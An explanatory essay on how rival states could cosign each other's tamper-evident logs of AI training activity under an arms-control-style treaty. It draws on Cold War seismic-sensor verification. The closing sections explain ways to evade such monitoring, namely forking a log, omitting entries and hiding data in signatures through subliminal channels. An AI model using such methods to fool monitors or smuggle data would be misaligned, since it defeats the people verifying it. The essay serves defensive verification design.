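# Rival States as Cosigning Witnesses of Each Other's AI Activity Logs

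## Activity logs, checkpoints and the reason to ask an adversary to sign

A tamper-evident log is a list of records that its keeper can extend but cannot rewrite without detection. Anyone who noted the state of the list yesterday can check today that yesterday's records are still there, unchanged and in the same order. The best-known use is Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that prove a website's identity to a browser. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021) wrote a specification for it, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, and remarked that the same mechanism could log any kind of binary data. Under an agreement to limit AI research, a state or a laboratory could keep such a log of its AI activity, and other governments, including hostile ones, could sign each published summary of it. The parts of this arrangement exist, but no published proposal appears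 to combine them all, so the steps that join them below are inferences.

The agreement itself does not exist either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft of one for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict research into better training algorithms and bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored sites. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties distrust each other and concede that the political will is missing.

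Governments have taken only small steps in this direction so far. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and open a channel for AI-related incidents. In November President Trump rejected global AI regulation while President Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the US government says the two leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but that neither side has explained how this will work.

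### What the log would hold

The simplest log entry could state that a training run began, the size its operator declared, and the approval it ran under. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya argues for a much more detailed record, with evidence of every individual workload, because totals such as a data centre's yearly training operations give too little information to catch covert work. The design is for rival nation states. It assumes that the state that owns the machines wants to break the rules in secret, and that the state checking on it wants to steal model weights, code and training data.

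For that reason, each state keeps the contents of its logs private and shares only a stream of hashes. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data. Anyone who has the data can compute its hash, and changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, but there is no practical way to recover the data from the hash. A state that hands over the hash of a record therefore commits itself to that record without revealing it.

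In outline, Cankaya's system places small devices called network taps on the links into and out of a group of AI servers, where they copy the traffic and hash it. The taps send signed hashes to the verifier, the party that demands the evidence. A splitter on the outgoing fibre gives the owner an identical copy, so the owner can recompute every hash and confirm that nothing else is leaking out. The owner keeps the full traffic and a manifest matching each stretch of hashes to a job. At any later time, the verifier can pick hashes at random. The owner must then feed the matching records into an isolated room of computers inside its own facility, where machines trusted by each side rerun the claimed work and compare results. If everything matches, only a confirmation leaves the room. If the owner cannot produce a record, or produces one with the wrong hash, it fails the challenge outright.

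Checking records at random keeps the effort small because the number of challenges needed does not depend on the total number of records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, then *k* random challenges hit at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For example, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 challenges detect misreporting in 0.1% of records with 96% confidence. By the same formula, if only one record in a million were false, 3,200 challenges would miss the misreporting more than 99% of the time. The method therefore suits cheating that leaves many false records, as a large hidden training run should.

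A hash can reveal the data behind it if that data is short. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of around 200,000, so a verifier who received one hash per token could hash the whole vocabulary in advance and look up each match. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a single specialised chip, running for a month, could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens. They recommend at least ten tokens per message, or one hash over a longer stretch of traffic. Short log entries such as "Run 1 ends" are also easy to guess, so the host would have to add a random string to each one before hashing it.

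The sampling formula also assumes that everybody draws from the same list. In a two-party arrangement, the verifier can store every hash as it arrives and be sure of its own copy. This is harder in an agreement with many members. On deliberately wasteful assumptions, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips would generate 6.3 × 10^15 hashes a year, or some 200 petabytes. Better batching would cut that by orders of magnitude, but a small country would still have little reason to store it all, and two countries with full copies would still need a way to check that they match. Cankaya raises a related open question, whether the taps might sign the roots of Merkle trees to protect against an owner who drops hashes before they reach the verifier. A Merkle tree reduces an entire list to one hash, so two countries could check whether their copies agree by comparing that hash.

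### A tree of four entries

From here on, State A is the host that runs the log, and seven other states are its witnesses. Each witness checks every new summary of A's log against the last one it signed, then signs the new one. A1 and A2 are A's allies. B is A's rival, and B1 and B2 are B's allies. N and M belong to neither side.

Suppose that A's log has four entries, numbered from zero:

- d0: Run 1 starts, declared size 5 × 10^21 operations
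- d1: Run 1 ends
- d2: Run 2 starts, declared size 3 × 10^23 operations, approval on file
- d3: Run 2 ends

A hashes each entry to get h0, h1, h2 and h3. A then hashes h0 followed by h1 to get h01, and h2 followed by h3 to get h23. Finally, A hashes h01 followed by h23 to get the root, R4.

```
            R4
          /    \
       h01      h23
       /  \     /  \
     h0   h1  h2   h3
```

Laurie and colleagues define a rule in which the computer puts a marker byte of 0 in front of an entry and 1 in front of a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The diagram shows everything else in the construction.

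A then signs a statement of the log's size (4) and root (R4). This signed statement, called a checkpoint, is tiny but commits A to the contents of all four entries. If A later reduced the declared size of Run 2 to get it under the approval threshold, h2 would change, which would change h23 and then the root. The log would no longer match the root A had signed.

A then adds two entries, d4 and d5. Their hashes combine into h45, and the new root R6 is the hash of R4 followed by h45. Suppose B signed the checkpoint at size 4, now receives one at size 6, and wants to check that the log still begins with the same four entries. A sends a consistency proof, which in this case is the single hash h45. B hashes the R4 it has on file together with h45 and compares the result with R6. If they match, B can confirm that the first four entries are unchanged without having seen any of the six.

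To cheat at this step, A would have to rewrite an old entry and then find a value that, hashed together with B's R4, gives the root of the rewritten log. That means finding two different inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible as long as the hash function is sound.

The proof is so short because four is a power of two, so the old tree is the left half of the new one, unchanged. It is less simple to go from three entries to four, the worked example in transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures*. The root of three entries is the hash of h01 followed by h2. A witness that holds that root needs h01, h2 and h3. It rebuilds the old root from the first two and the new root from all three. If both are correct, the new log is the old log plus one record. The proof for a log of *n* entries never needs more than log2(*n*) + 1 hashes, with the logarithm rounded up. For a log of the 6.3 × 10^15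 hashes a year estimated above, the limit is 54 hashes, or less than two kilobytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

### One host, two histories

Consistency proofs stop A from rewriting a history that a witness has already seen. They do nothing to stop A from writing two.

Suppose that after the fourth entry A carries out a training run far above the permitted size. N's inspectors visited the site that week and saw the machines at work, so the history A sends to N has to account for that activity. In that history, A records a small run, below the threshold for approval. N has no computers with which to rerun the work, so A doesn't expect N to challenge the entry. B does have them and would pick exactly those records to rerun, so A leaves the run out of the history it sends to B.

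| | History shown to B | History shown to N |
|---|---|---|
| Entries 0 to 3 | d0, d1, d2, d3 | d0, d1, d2, d3 |
| Entry 4 | Maintenance starts, machines idle | Run 3 starts, declared size 8 × 10^21 |
| Entry 5 | Maintenance ends | Run 3 ends |
| Consistency proof from size 4 | h45 | h45* |
| Root at size 6 | R6, the hash of R4 and h45 | R6*, the hash of R4 and h45* |

B hashes R4 with h45 and gets R6, while N hashes R4 with h45* and gets R6*, so both are satisfied. Each history is a sound append-only log with a valid signature from A on every checkpoint. This is a fork, also called a split view, in which the same host signs two checkpoints that cannot belong to one history.

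B and N expose the trick as soon as they compare checkpoints. They hold two statements, both signed by A, that give different roots for a log of size 6. Anybody can see that these conflict without seeing the entries or trusting B or N. If the sizes differ, for instance if N's checkpoint is at size 7, the roots would differ even in an honest log, so somebody has to ask A for a consistency proof from 6 to 7. A cannot build one, but a missing proof is slightly weaker evidence than two signed statements that contradict each other.

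A fork is also permanent. Every later checkpoint that B accepts must extend R6, every one that N accepts must extend R6*, and no entry A adds can rejoin the branches. A therefore has to keep B and N from comparing checkpoints for as long as the agreement lasts. This matters for the kind of cheat Cankaya has in mind, who wants to stay undetected and so fails after a single mistake.

How easily A can fork the log depends on where the entries come from. If B has taps in A's data centre that report straight to B, A can hardly show B a false list of traffic hashes. A could more easily deceive states that have no taps there, or falsify entries that no tap produces, such as the declared purpose of a run or a report on research done by people at whiteboards.

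### Why ask B?

A's signature does not help against a fork, because A signed both sides of it. A signature shows who made a statement but cannot show that the signer made no other. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can evade their auditing by showing inconsistent views to different clients, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedies outside their specification. A browser may be able to accept this gap, but B cannot when it needs to know whether A is breaking their treaty.

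The remedy is to have other parties sign as well. A witness adds its own dated signature, a cosignature, to a checkpoint only after checking that it extends the last one the witness signed. A relying party is anyone who must decide whether to accept a checkpoint, such as a treaty member, an inspector or a court. It accepts only checkpoints that carry enough cosignatures to meet its quorum rule. If N insisted on B's cosignature in the fork described earlier, A would have to bring R6* to B. B has already signed a different root for size 6, so it would refuse, and it would then hold both conflicting roots as evidence.

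Any honest witness could do this job. The case for B is an inference from its incentives, and no experiment supports it. A secret training run by A threatens B more than anyone else, so B has the best reason to run the check every time, keep every old checkpoint and raise the alarm if something fails to match. A1 relies on A's army for protection and may prefer not to know. N may not care enough to keep the software running. A also benefits from having B as a witness, because a clean record vouched for by A's friends will persuade few people in B's capital, while B will find it hard to dismiss a history it has been signing itself.

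A gives up little secrecy, because B sees only a few hashes and the size and date of each checkpoint. But if the log suddenly grew ten times faster, B could infer that A's laboratories are busy. A could make this harder by publishing on a fixed schedule and padding the log with empty entries.

B may remain hostile even when A behaves well, and may refuse to sign a valid checkpoint. If the quorum rule requires B's cosignature, A's log stalls and A appears to be the party in breach. B can then demand a concession in return for signing, perhaps the end of an export ban.

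B may also falsely accuse A of forking the log, either deliberately or by mistake. Cankaya observes that the parties can't tell from a hash mismatch alone whether the cause was an attempt to cheat, a flipped bit in memory or a software error, and that an agreement will quickly collapse if its members treat every fault as a deliberate violation. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a procedure for determining whether a fault was due to error or malice, but doesn't specify the procedure.

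Allies could also collude. A1 and A2 could double-sign, meaning that they sign both sides of A's fork, R6 for one audience and R6* for another. They count as two witnesses but may act as a bloc, double-signing or refusing together, and B1 and B2 may do the same for B. This makes it hard to escape B's refusals by leaving B out of the quorum rule, because the fewer signatures A needs from the other side, the more of the quorum it can fill with its own allies.

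## What a state's cosignature proves and what it leaves open

Engineers have already worked out what a witness should check before it signs. C2SP, a community project that publishes specifications for cryptographic software, covers the exchange between host and witness in its *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* and the signature in *Transparency Log Cosignatures*. The project designed both for a public network of witnesses serving many kinds of log. Neither document depends on what the entries contain, so A and B could adopt both with few changes.

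### The exchange between host and witness

Suppose, as before, that B has signed A's checkpoint at size 4, and A now wants a signature at size 6. A sends B a single message containing:

- the old size, 4, which should be the size B last signed
- the consistency proof, in this case the single hash h45
- the new checkpoint, with the log's name, its size (6), its root (R6) and A's signature

The proof may contain at most 63 hashes, which is enough for a log of 2^62 entries by the formula given earlier. A would need more than 700 years to write that many entries at the rate estimated for a cluster of 100,000 chips.

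B's server then goes through these steps:

1. It looks up the log's name and stops if B does not serve that log.
2. It checks A's signature against a key that B already holds, and ignores signatures from any other key.
3. It compares the old size in the message with the size in B's own records. If they differ, it sends back B's figure so that A can try again with the right proof.
4. It checks the proof from the stored root to the new one. If the two sizes are equal, the roots must be identical.
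5. It saves the new size and root.
6. It returns a cosignature with the date and time.

If a check fails, A gets an unsigned error code instead. The fork described earlier fails at step 4, and A cannot avoid this by giving the old size as 4, because then step 3 fails.

Steps 3 to 5 must be atomic, meaning that no other request can interrupt them. Suppose B's programmers overlooked this. A sends the size-4 checkpoint a second time, which the protocol allows and which A might do to get a newer date on it. At the same moment, A sends the checkpoint at size 6. B's record is still at size 4, so both requests pass their checks. The server saves size 6 and signs R6. It then finishes the other request, saves size 4 over size 6, and signs R4 again. B's record now shows R4, with no trace of R6. When A sends R6\* with the proof h45\*, the server compares them with R4, finds nothing wrong, and signs,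 so B has double-signed even though it is honest.

The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol* describes the same race with two checkpoints of different sizes. It also requires the witness to save its record before it replies, so that a power cut cannot leave a signature in circulation that B has no record of. Neither rule helps if B's technicians restore the server from last week's backup, which also returns the record to an earlier state. A state would be wise to keep a separate archive of everything it has signed and check it before restarting.

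### What B states by signing

In the newer of C2SP's two formats, B signs its own name, the time, the log's name, and the tree's size and root. By signing, B states that this tree is consistent with every earlier view of A's log that B has seen, and that it is the largest B had seen at that time.

B's cosignature attests only to what B itself has seen. In 2022 the developers of Sigsum, a project that builds logs for digital signatures, debated how much a relying party should infer from a single cosignature. Rasmus Dahlberg answered that it means only that nobody has shown the witness a split view, so one could still exist. Niels Möller later divided the cosignature's meaning into three claims: the witness has seen this tree, it is the most recent one the witness has seen from this log, and it includes everything the witness has cosigned before. Möller thought it confusing to read any of these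 as a claim that the log is append-only.

The disagreement matters much less once a relying party holds two of B's signatures. If B signed the log at size 4 and again at size 6, B vouches that the first four entries are all still in the log. With only one signature, the relying party knows that B has this root on file and that B should notice if A later contradicts it.

A might try to get B's signature onto other claims. The checkpoint format lets a host add extra lines of text, so A could add "All runs within treaty limits". Under C2SP's older signature format, B's signature would cover that line. The specification warns that the witness makes no statement about such lines, but a newspaper is unlikely to know this. The newer format leaves extra lines out of what the witness signs, which is a good reason for rivals to choose it. C2SP's *Transparency Log Checkpoints* advises against such lines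 in any case.

B can also vouch for more. *Transparency Log Cosignatures* allows a witness to announce that signatures from a given key carry an additional statement, for example that the witness keeps a full copy of the log. B could therefore keep a second key and use it only to sign checkpoints for which it has confirmed that every hash from its network taps appears in A's log. No specification defines this statement, but a signature carrying it would be far more useful to N than B's ordinary signature.

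### False entries and missing ones

Suppose that A logs a run at 8 × 10^21 operations when it really used 10^25. B receives a root and a few hashes, checks that they fit, and signs. B never sees the entry, so it cannot tell that the number is false. Mih (2026) states in *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* that witnesses can faithfully certify a log in which every record is untrue. The text is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. It describes a system almost exactly like A's, in which the owner keeps the log private and shares only checkpoints.

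B's signature does stop A from changing its account later. If an informant produces the power bills for the run, A can't revise the figure it logged to match them. The signature also limits backdating. Suppose A starts a run on Monday without approval, hears on Thursday morning that inspectors are coming, and forges an approval dated Sunday. If B signs every evening, the forgery can only enter the log after Wednesday's checkpoint, and the inspectors can see that it did. Mih puts the window for backdating at the interval between checkpoints plus the time the witness takes to respond.

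A can more easily leave an entry out of its log than remove it later. Once B has signed a checkpoint that covers d2, A can no longer remove that entry, but if A never logged the run, every proof still verifies. Mih concedes that witnessing cannot show that the owner logged everything or that it has no second log.

Some omissions can still leave evidence. IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026), an Internet-Draft on logs for AI agents, recommends that the log's operator return a signed receipt as soon as it accepts an entry. If the entry never appears under a later checkpoint, whoever holds the receipt can publish it. B's taps could use the same method. A tap would submit a hash, A's server would sign a receipt, and B would check that the hash is in the log by the next checkpoint. This would not help with entries that only A can write, such as the purpose of a run.

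### Data centres that A never declared

Perfect records from every declared site would still leave out a site that A has kept secret. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) reviews 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on AI research and concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem. They need not be large, since Scher cites an estimate by Barnett that around half of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than 8 H100 chips to develop. The draft agreement described earlier lets anyone keep the equivalent of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored sites, so a good deal of forbidden research would fit on hardware that nobody has to declare.

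Scher expects AI systems to make this worse. A secret project today needs scarce human experts, who may talk or whose absence from their usual jobs may be noticed. Once AI systems are good enough at research to replace those experts, a secret project will need only chips.

Signatures from rival states don't help find such a place. Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find one, and rates records kept by the monitored organisation as weaker evidence than auditors stationed inside it. There is even a risk that politicians in N will see several years of clean checkpoints, all signed by A's enemies, and decide they can cut the budget for looking elsewhere.

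The log could help at one point, when A wants to use what it has learned. A small secret cluster is enough to test ideas but not to train a large model, and most of A's chips are in declared data centres. Scher therefore recommends reviewing the training done there for unfamiliar methods. If A's log entries included a hash of the training code, cosignatures would keep A from swapping in harmless-looking code when the reviewers arrived.

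### First signatures and old checkpoints

When a witness has never seen a log before, the old size is zero and the proof is empty. The witness has nothing to compare the checkpoint with, so its signature shows little more than that A signed the checkpoint too. A could exploit this by closing its log and opening another under a new name, with a history that suits it better, and every witness would start again from zero and sign.

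IETF's *The Agent Record* also notes that a witness returns to this condition if somebody deletes its stored state, and forbids verifiers to treat a log as witnessed based on a first signature. That rule is hard to apply with C2SP's format because the signed message has no field for the previous size, so a relying party with a single cosignature can't tell whether it was the witness's first. The agreement could deal with most of this by fixing each log's name and opening checkpoint, and by requiring any witness that joins later to start from a checkpoint the others have already signed.

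Mih includes the previous size and root in the checkpoint itself, so that everyone can see which checkpoint it is meant to extend. If these do not match the last checkpoint the witness accepted, the witness must refuse to sign and must treat the mismatch as evidence that the host has altered the log. This could cause trouble between rivals if B's server were down on Tuesday, because Wednesday's checkpoint would refer to one that B never received. Unless A delivered Tuesday's checkpoint first, B would have to treat its own outage as evidence that A had altered the log. C2SP's witness instead replies with the log size it has on file, and A sends a proof starting from that size.

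A can also mislead people with a checkpoint that is genuine but old. An inspector who gets all checkpoints from A might ask for the latest one in June and receive March's, with valid cosignatures. The inspector would never see the three months of entries that the witnesses have signed since then. In a discussion at Sigsum (2021), developers called this a slow-down attack and noted that it leaves no proof of wrongdoing, because neither the log nor any witness has signed anything improper.

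The developers disagreed about the remedy. Martin Hutchinson wanted people who monitor a log to collect checkpoints from several sources. Dahlberg thought this would be easy to get wrong and preferred to have witnesses check the date. C2SP now requires witnesses to date every cosignature they return through its protocol. If A has also promised a daily checkpoint, as Mih would require of any host that publishes checkpoints, the inspector can reject the March checkpoint immediately.

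This relies on witnesses to date their signatures honestly. The Sigsum discussion compares the problem to a man signing a contract two weeks late under the date already on the page, which nobody can prove afterwards. A1 could put a June date on March's checkpoint as a favour to A. If A1 had already signed a later checkpoint, it would contradict itself, because a dated cosignature also states that this is the largest tree the witness has seen. But someone would have to find both signatures to notice the contradiction.

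C2SP has not yet settled how people who monitor a log should get an up-to-date view of it. A hostile witness is more useful here than a neutral volunteer, because the inspector can ask B how large the log was when it last signed, and B will answer willingly.

### If B already has every hash

In Cankaya's design, B's taps send B the traffic hashes directly. If those were the only entries in A's log, B could build the tree on its own computers and compare roots with A. B would need no consistency proof, and signing would add nothing to the protection its stored hashes already give it.

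The signature lets everyone else confirm that B has seen the same checkpoint they have. N, for example, has no taps and cannot store 200 petabytes of hashes, but it can check B's signature offline with a public key in a fraction of a millisecond, even years later.

B's cosignature also gives A evidence against a false accusation, which A would not have if B merely watched. Suppose that in March, B announces that A has rewritten its January entries, but has no signed checkpoint to prove it. A can produce B's January cosignature, along with a proof that the present log extends the same root. B can then no longer claim that it never received that checkpoint, or that it saw a different one of the same size at the time, without implicating itself in double-signing. Without the cosignature, the other members would have only A's word against B's.

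The receipt does not commit B to anything more. By signing it, B does not agree that A's runs were legal or that the log entries are true. The agreement between the states should probably say this plainly, because B's government will have to explain to its own public why it keeps cosigning an enemy's logs.

B could also disown a signature by claiming that somebody had stolen its key. *The Agent Record* acknowledges that nobody can distinguish a thief's signatures from the owner's until the owner revokes the key. Its design records each revocation in the log, so everyone can tell which signatures came before it. States would also need a deadline for reporting thefts. Otherwise, B could claim in March that its key had been stolen just before the January checkpoint.

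For disputes like these, both sides need old checkpoints. C2SP only requires a witness to store the latest one for each log, but Mih recommends keeping them all.

### What the checkpoints give away

How much B can infer from the growth of A's log depends on what A records. If A logs one entry when a run starts and another when it ends, and the log grows from 4 to 6 entries overnight, B may guess that A completed one run. If A logs every stretch of network traffic, the log's size roughly indicates how active the whole data centre is. B may already know this from its taps, but B1 and M do not.

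The information can also reach parties A did not intend. A C2SP witness does not authenticate callers. Anyone who has an old checkpoint signed by A can submit it with an old size of zero, and the witness replies with the size it last signed. A state outside the agreement could repeat this every hour to track the growth of A's log. Some operators publish the figures themselves. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a test server whose public statistics include the number of requests for each log and the log sizes it has observed. Publishing them helps find bugs in a public log, but A would want the agreement to forbid it.

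A can hide the timing of its activity by publishing in batches. With one checkpoint a day, B learns the day's total but not whether the machines were busy at noon or at midnight. A can also hide the total by building a separate tree for each day and adding only its root to the main log, which then grows by one entry a day. But A can still rearrange anything that B has not yet signed, so a daily checkpoint gives A up to a day to alter the record after an incident. A checkpoint every five minutes cuts that time to five minutes but gives B a nearly live feed.

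The other option is padding, where A could commit to 10,000 entries a day and fill the unused places with hashes of random strings. B would learn only that A had no more than 10,000 real entries. On an unusually busy day, A would have to hold some entries back until the next day or let B see the spike. Mih permits padding but does not define a scheme for it.

Padding also makes random inspections less effective. If nine out of ten entries are padding, the false records make up a tenth of their former share of the log, and B needs about ten times as many challenges, or some 32,000 instead of the 3,200 in the earlier example. A could tell B which entries to skip, but then B would know the real total. The daily tree also leaks the amount of activity, though less precisely. The proof that a record belongs to a tree gets one hash longer each time the tree doubles in size, so B can tell from a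 single opened record roughly how busy that day was. That information can stay inside the isolated room described earlier if the check takes place there.

### Costs and readiness

Computing power is no obstacle. In *Think Global, Act Local*, Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) built and timed a witness system on an ordinary workstation. Their checkpoint is 112 bytes: 32 for the root, 8 for the size, 8 for the time and 64 for the host's signature. A cosignature adds 64 bytes.

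| Operation | Time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Check a consistency proof (67 million entries, 30 of them new) | 6 |
| Make a signature | 90 |
| Check a signature | 184 |

A witness does each of these once per checkpoint, which takes 280 microseconds in total, so it can handle about 3,500 checkpoints a second one at a time. When Meiklejohn and colleagues simulated the whole exchange with a tenth-of-a-second delay on every connection, it took less than half a second in two of their three scenarios. In the third, which had few witnesses, many of them offline or dishonest, it took about three seconds. Nearly all of that time was spent waiting for the network.

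Signatures have since grown. C2SP now recommends ML-DSA-44, a scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, which produces signatures of 2,420 bytes. States that may want to rely on a signature decades from now have good reason to accept the extra size. A checkpoint signed by A and all seven witnesses would carry about 19 kilobytes of signatures. At one checkpoint every five minutes, ten years of them would take up about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A government would spend far more on guarding the key and keeping someone on duty around the clock to deal with faults.

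Nobody has much experience of running witnesses as a service that others depend on. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians around the world hold 15 small dedicated devices called ArmoredWitnesses, but a single team at Google is responsible for all of them. In 2026 the same team offered witnesses for development and staging (a rehearsal for real use) and was still preparing one for production. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* reports that IPng's staging witness has passed load tests at 600 requests a second and 50,000 logs, but its production witness has no launch date. Geomys monitors its staging witness but does not page anybody at night when it fails. All three operators can easily handle the volume that a treaty would generate, but none of them has to deal with a host that would profit from a fault.

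Work on logs for AI systems is at an even earlier stage, though the IETF has finished some of the general parts. According to slides for a July working-group meeting (IETF, 2026), its standard format for log receipts came out in June, but the group was still considering whether to adopt the tree structure on which Mih's draft depends. Several individuals submitted drafts on AI agents during the year, but the IETF has endorsed none of them. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes tamper-evident records of what agents do. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) would combine such records with evidence about the machine that produced them. A third draft, AGTP-LOG, leaves the role of witnesses to be defined in a later version.

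*The Agent Record* describes the system that is furthest along. It is in use for more than 600 AI agents, with a checkpoint and a witness's signature every five minutes, but no outsider has yet rebuilt the checking software from the text alone. Reviewers of the original software found that it sometimes verified a signature with a key supplied by the file it was checking, so a forger could include their own key. The project's own audit then found that the software would accept forged consistency proofs for logs of more than 2^32 entries, because it halved large numbers incorrectly. A's log would pass that size in its first 22 seconds at the rate estimated for a cluster of 100,000 chips. The developers have fixed both faults.

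## Records that two enemies can both trust: the nuclear test-ban sensor problem

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem during Cold War negotiations over a nuclear test ban. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, so each country could watch for secret tests by placing seismometers on the other's territory. The hardware was feasible. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* recounts that the US weapons laboratory fielded an unattended seismic station in less than 18 months in the late 1970s. The harder problem was giving each government a reason to believe data from a machine in enemy territory, and to let a machine built by the enemy transmit from its own.

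Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, documented the laboratory's answer in a series of papers. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (Simmons, 1988) announced a complete technical solution after nearly two decades of development. Simmons calls the country where the sensor stands the host (here A) and the country that wants its data the monitor (here B), and he assumes both are deceitful. N is a third party that has to judge their disputes.

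### What each state could gain by cheating

| | By forging or altering data | By disowning data |
|---|---|---|
| A, the host | Hides a test behind an old recording of quiet ground | Claims that B invented the trace of a real explosion |
| B, the monitor | Invents an explosion as a pretext for leaving the treaty | Claims that A faked a record that clears A |
| N, the third party | Doctors its copy to help an ally | Denies having received data that embarrass an ally |

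*The Practice of Authentication* (Simmons, 1986) compares such disputes to a disagreement between a customer and a broker, in which the broker may have invented an order or the customer may be denying a real one. Ordinary cryptography protects two parties who trust each other from an outsider, but here the parties exchanging messages are the most likely to lie about them.

A also worries that B will use the sensor to spy. Seismometers near a military base could pick up more than explosions, and A cannot tell what else B has put in the box.

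### Four designs and their faults

The simplest design encrypts everything with a key that only B and its sensor hold. In an example from Simmons (1985), *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the sensor adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits as one block. B decrypts the block and accepts it only if the zeros are there. If A makes up a block, the chance that it decrypts to a message with those zeros is 1 in 65,536. This protects B, but A has to let messages it cannot read leave the country.

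If B shares the key with A in advance, A can encrypt false readings. If B instead hands over each key just after the message that used it, A can read the message only when it is too late to stop it. Once A and B both hold the key, either could have written the message, so B can forge a reading of an explosion and N cannot tell.

Public-key cryptography removes the first of these difficulties. The sensor signs each reading with a secret key, and A receives the matching public key in advance. A can then check every message before passing it on, but cannot forge one. Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* describes such a seismometer, with a tamper-proof module that signs each block of data for both countries and perhaps for the United Nations. In a later design for monitoring warheads, by Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014), the host also reviews the signed data before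 forwarding them to the monitor.

But B built the sensor and may have kept a copy of its secret key. B can still forge the record of an explosion, and A can deny a real one by accusing B of forgery. B could also publish the key, after which nobody would trust any record from that sensor, including the ones that clear A.

The remaining design therefore needs a contribution from each side. *A New Family of Authentication Protocols* (Anderson, Bergadano and colleagues) describes an early version that the company TRW designed in the 1970s for sensors in missile silos. Each message went through a Russian encryption device and then an American one. After all the parties had logged the result, they released the keys to one another and to outside monitors. Anyone with the keys could then encrypt a false message, so the copies logged before the release served as the proof. According to the paper,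 the designers preferred this to public-key methods because neither superpower would trust a device built by the other, and public keys then seemed to add little.

Simmons's 1988 solution also chains two or more authentication channels together. It meets five requirements:

- Each participant needs to trust only the part that it contributed.
- No part of the data has to be secret from any participant at any time.
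- No party, and no group smaller than all of them together, can produce an undetectable forgery.
- No party acting alone can lessen the others' confidence that the data are authentic.
- Arguments from logic can persuade third parties, such as arbiters, that the data are authentic.

With two channels, B gains little by publishing its own key, because a forger would still need A's.

### A message hidden in a signature

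Simmons also found that a sensor could send out hidden information in messages that A had read and approved. ScienceBlogs (2018) retells Simmons's account of how this came up. The United States planned to shuttle 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, and a sealed unit in each silo would report whether a missile was there. The Soviets were to supply the cryptographic module. Simmons realised that the module could hide the silo's identity in its reply, which would tell the Soviets where to aim. One of the blog's readers doubts the treaty background and thinks Simmons may have confused two types of missile, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the story.

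Suppose B's sensor has two secret keys and A's public key fits both. A can decrypt the message and find the correct reading, with nothing added, whichever key the sensor uses. B knows both keys, so it can tell which one the sensor used. Each message therefore gives B one extra bit, a 0 or a 1. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

In this version, the hidden bits leave fewer bits for authentication. Identifying one of 1,000 silos takes ten bits. If the sensor took them from the 16-bit check described above, six would remain, and A's chance of guessing an acceptable message would rise from 1 in 65,536 to 1 in 64.

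Simmons then showed that some signature schemes carry hidden messages at no such cost. One of them, by Taher ElGamal, is small enough to work through by hand if the numbers are tiny. Let everyone know the prime 23, the base 5 and the sensor's public key, 10. The secret key is 3, because 5^3 = 125, which leaves 10 on division by 23. To sign the reading 16, the sensor does the following:

1. It picks a number *r* that has no factor in common with 22, supposedly at random.
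2. It computes *x*, the remainder of 5^*r* on division by 23.
3. It finds *y* such that 3*x* + *ry* leaves the remainder 16 on division by 22.

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). Anyone can check it by confirming that 10^*x* × *x*^*y* leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 23, as 5^16 does.

If the sensor picks *r* = 9, the signature is (11, 3). If it picks 13, the signature is (21, 15). Both are valid, and A has no reason to prefer one. But B knows the secret key, so it can solve the equation in step 3 for *r*, recovering 9 from the first signature and 13 from the second. The sensor can therefore send B a hidden message by using it as *r*. At realistic sizes, the hidden message can be as long as the open one, and finding it is as hard for A as breaking the signature scheme.

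### Signatures that leave an AI site

B's taps in A's data centre could use the same trick. The splitter described earlier lets A recompute every hash that a tap sends, but A cannot recompute a signature without the tap's secret key. If a tap signed 1,000 batches of hashes a second and hid 32 bytes in each signature, it could send B about a terabyte a year, enough for the weights of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter.

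A might also want to hide messages in its own signatures. Even if the agreement seals a data centre to stop A from taking out the results of secret work, the checkpoints still have to leave. By hiding 32 bytes in each signature and signing every five minutes, A could smuggle out 3.4 megabytes a year, which is far too little for a large model but plenty to describe a better training algorithm.

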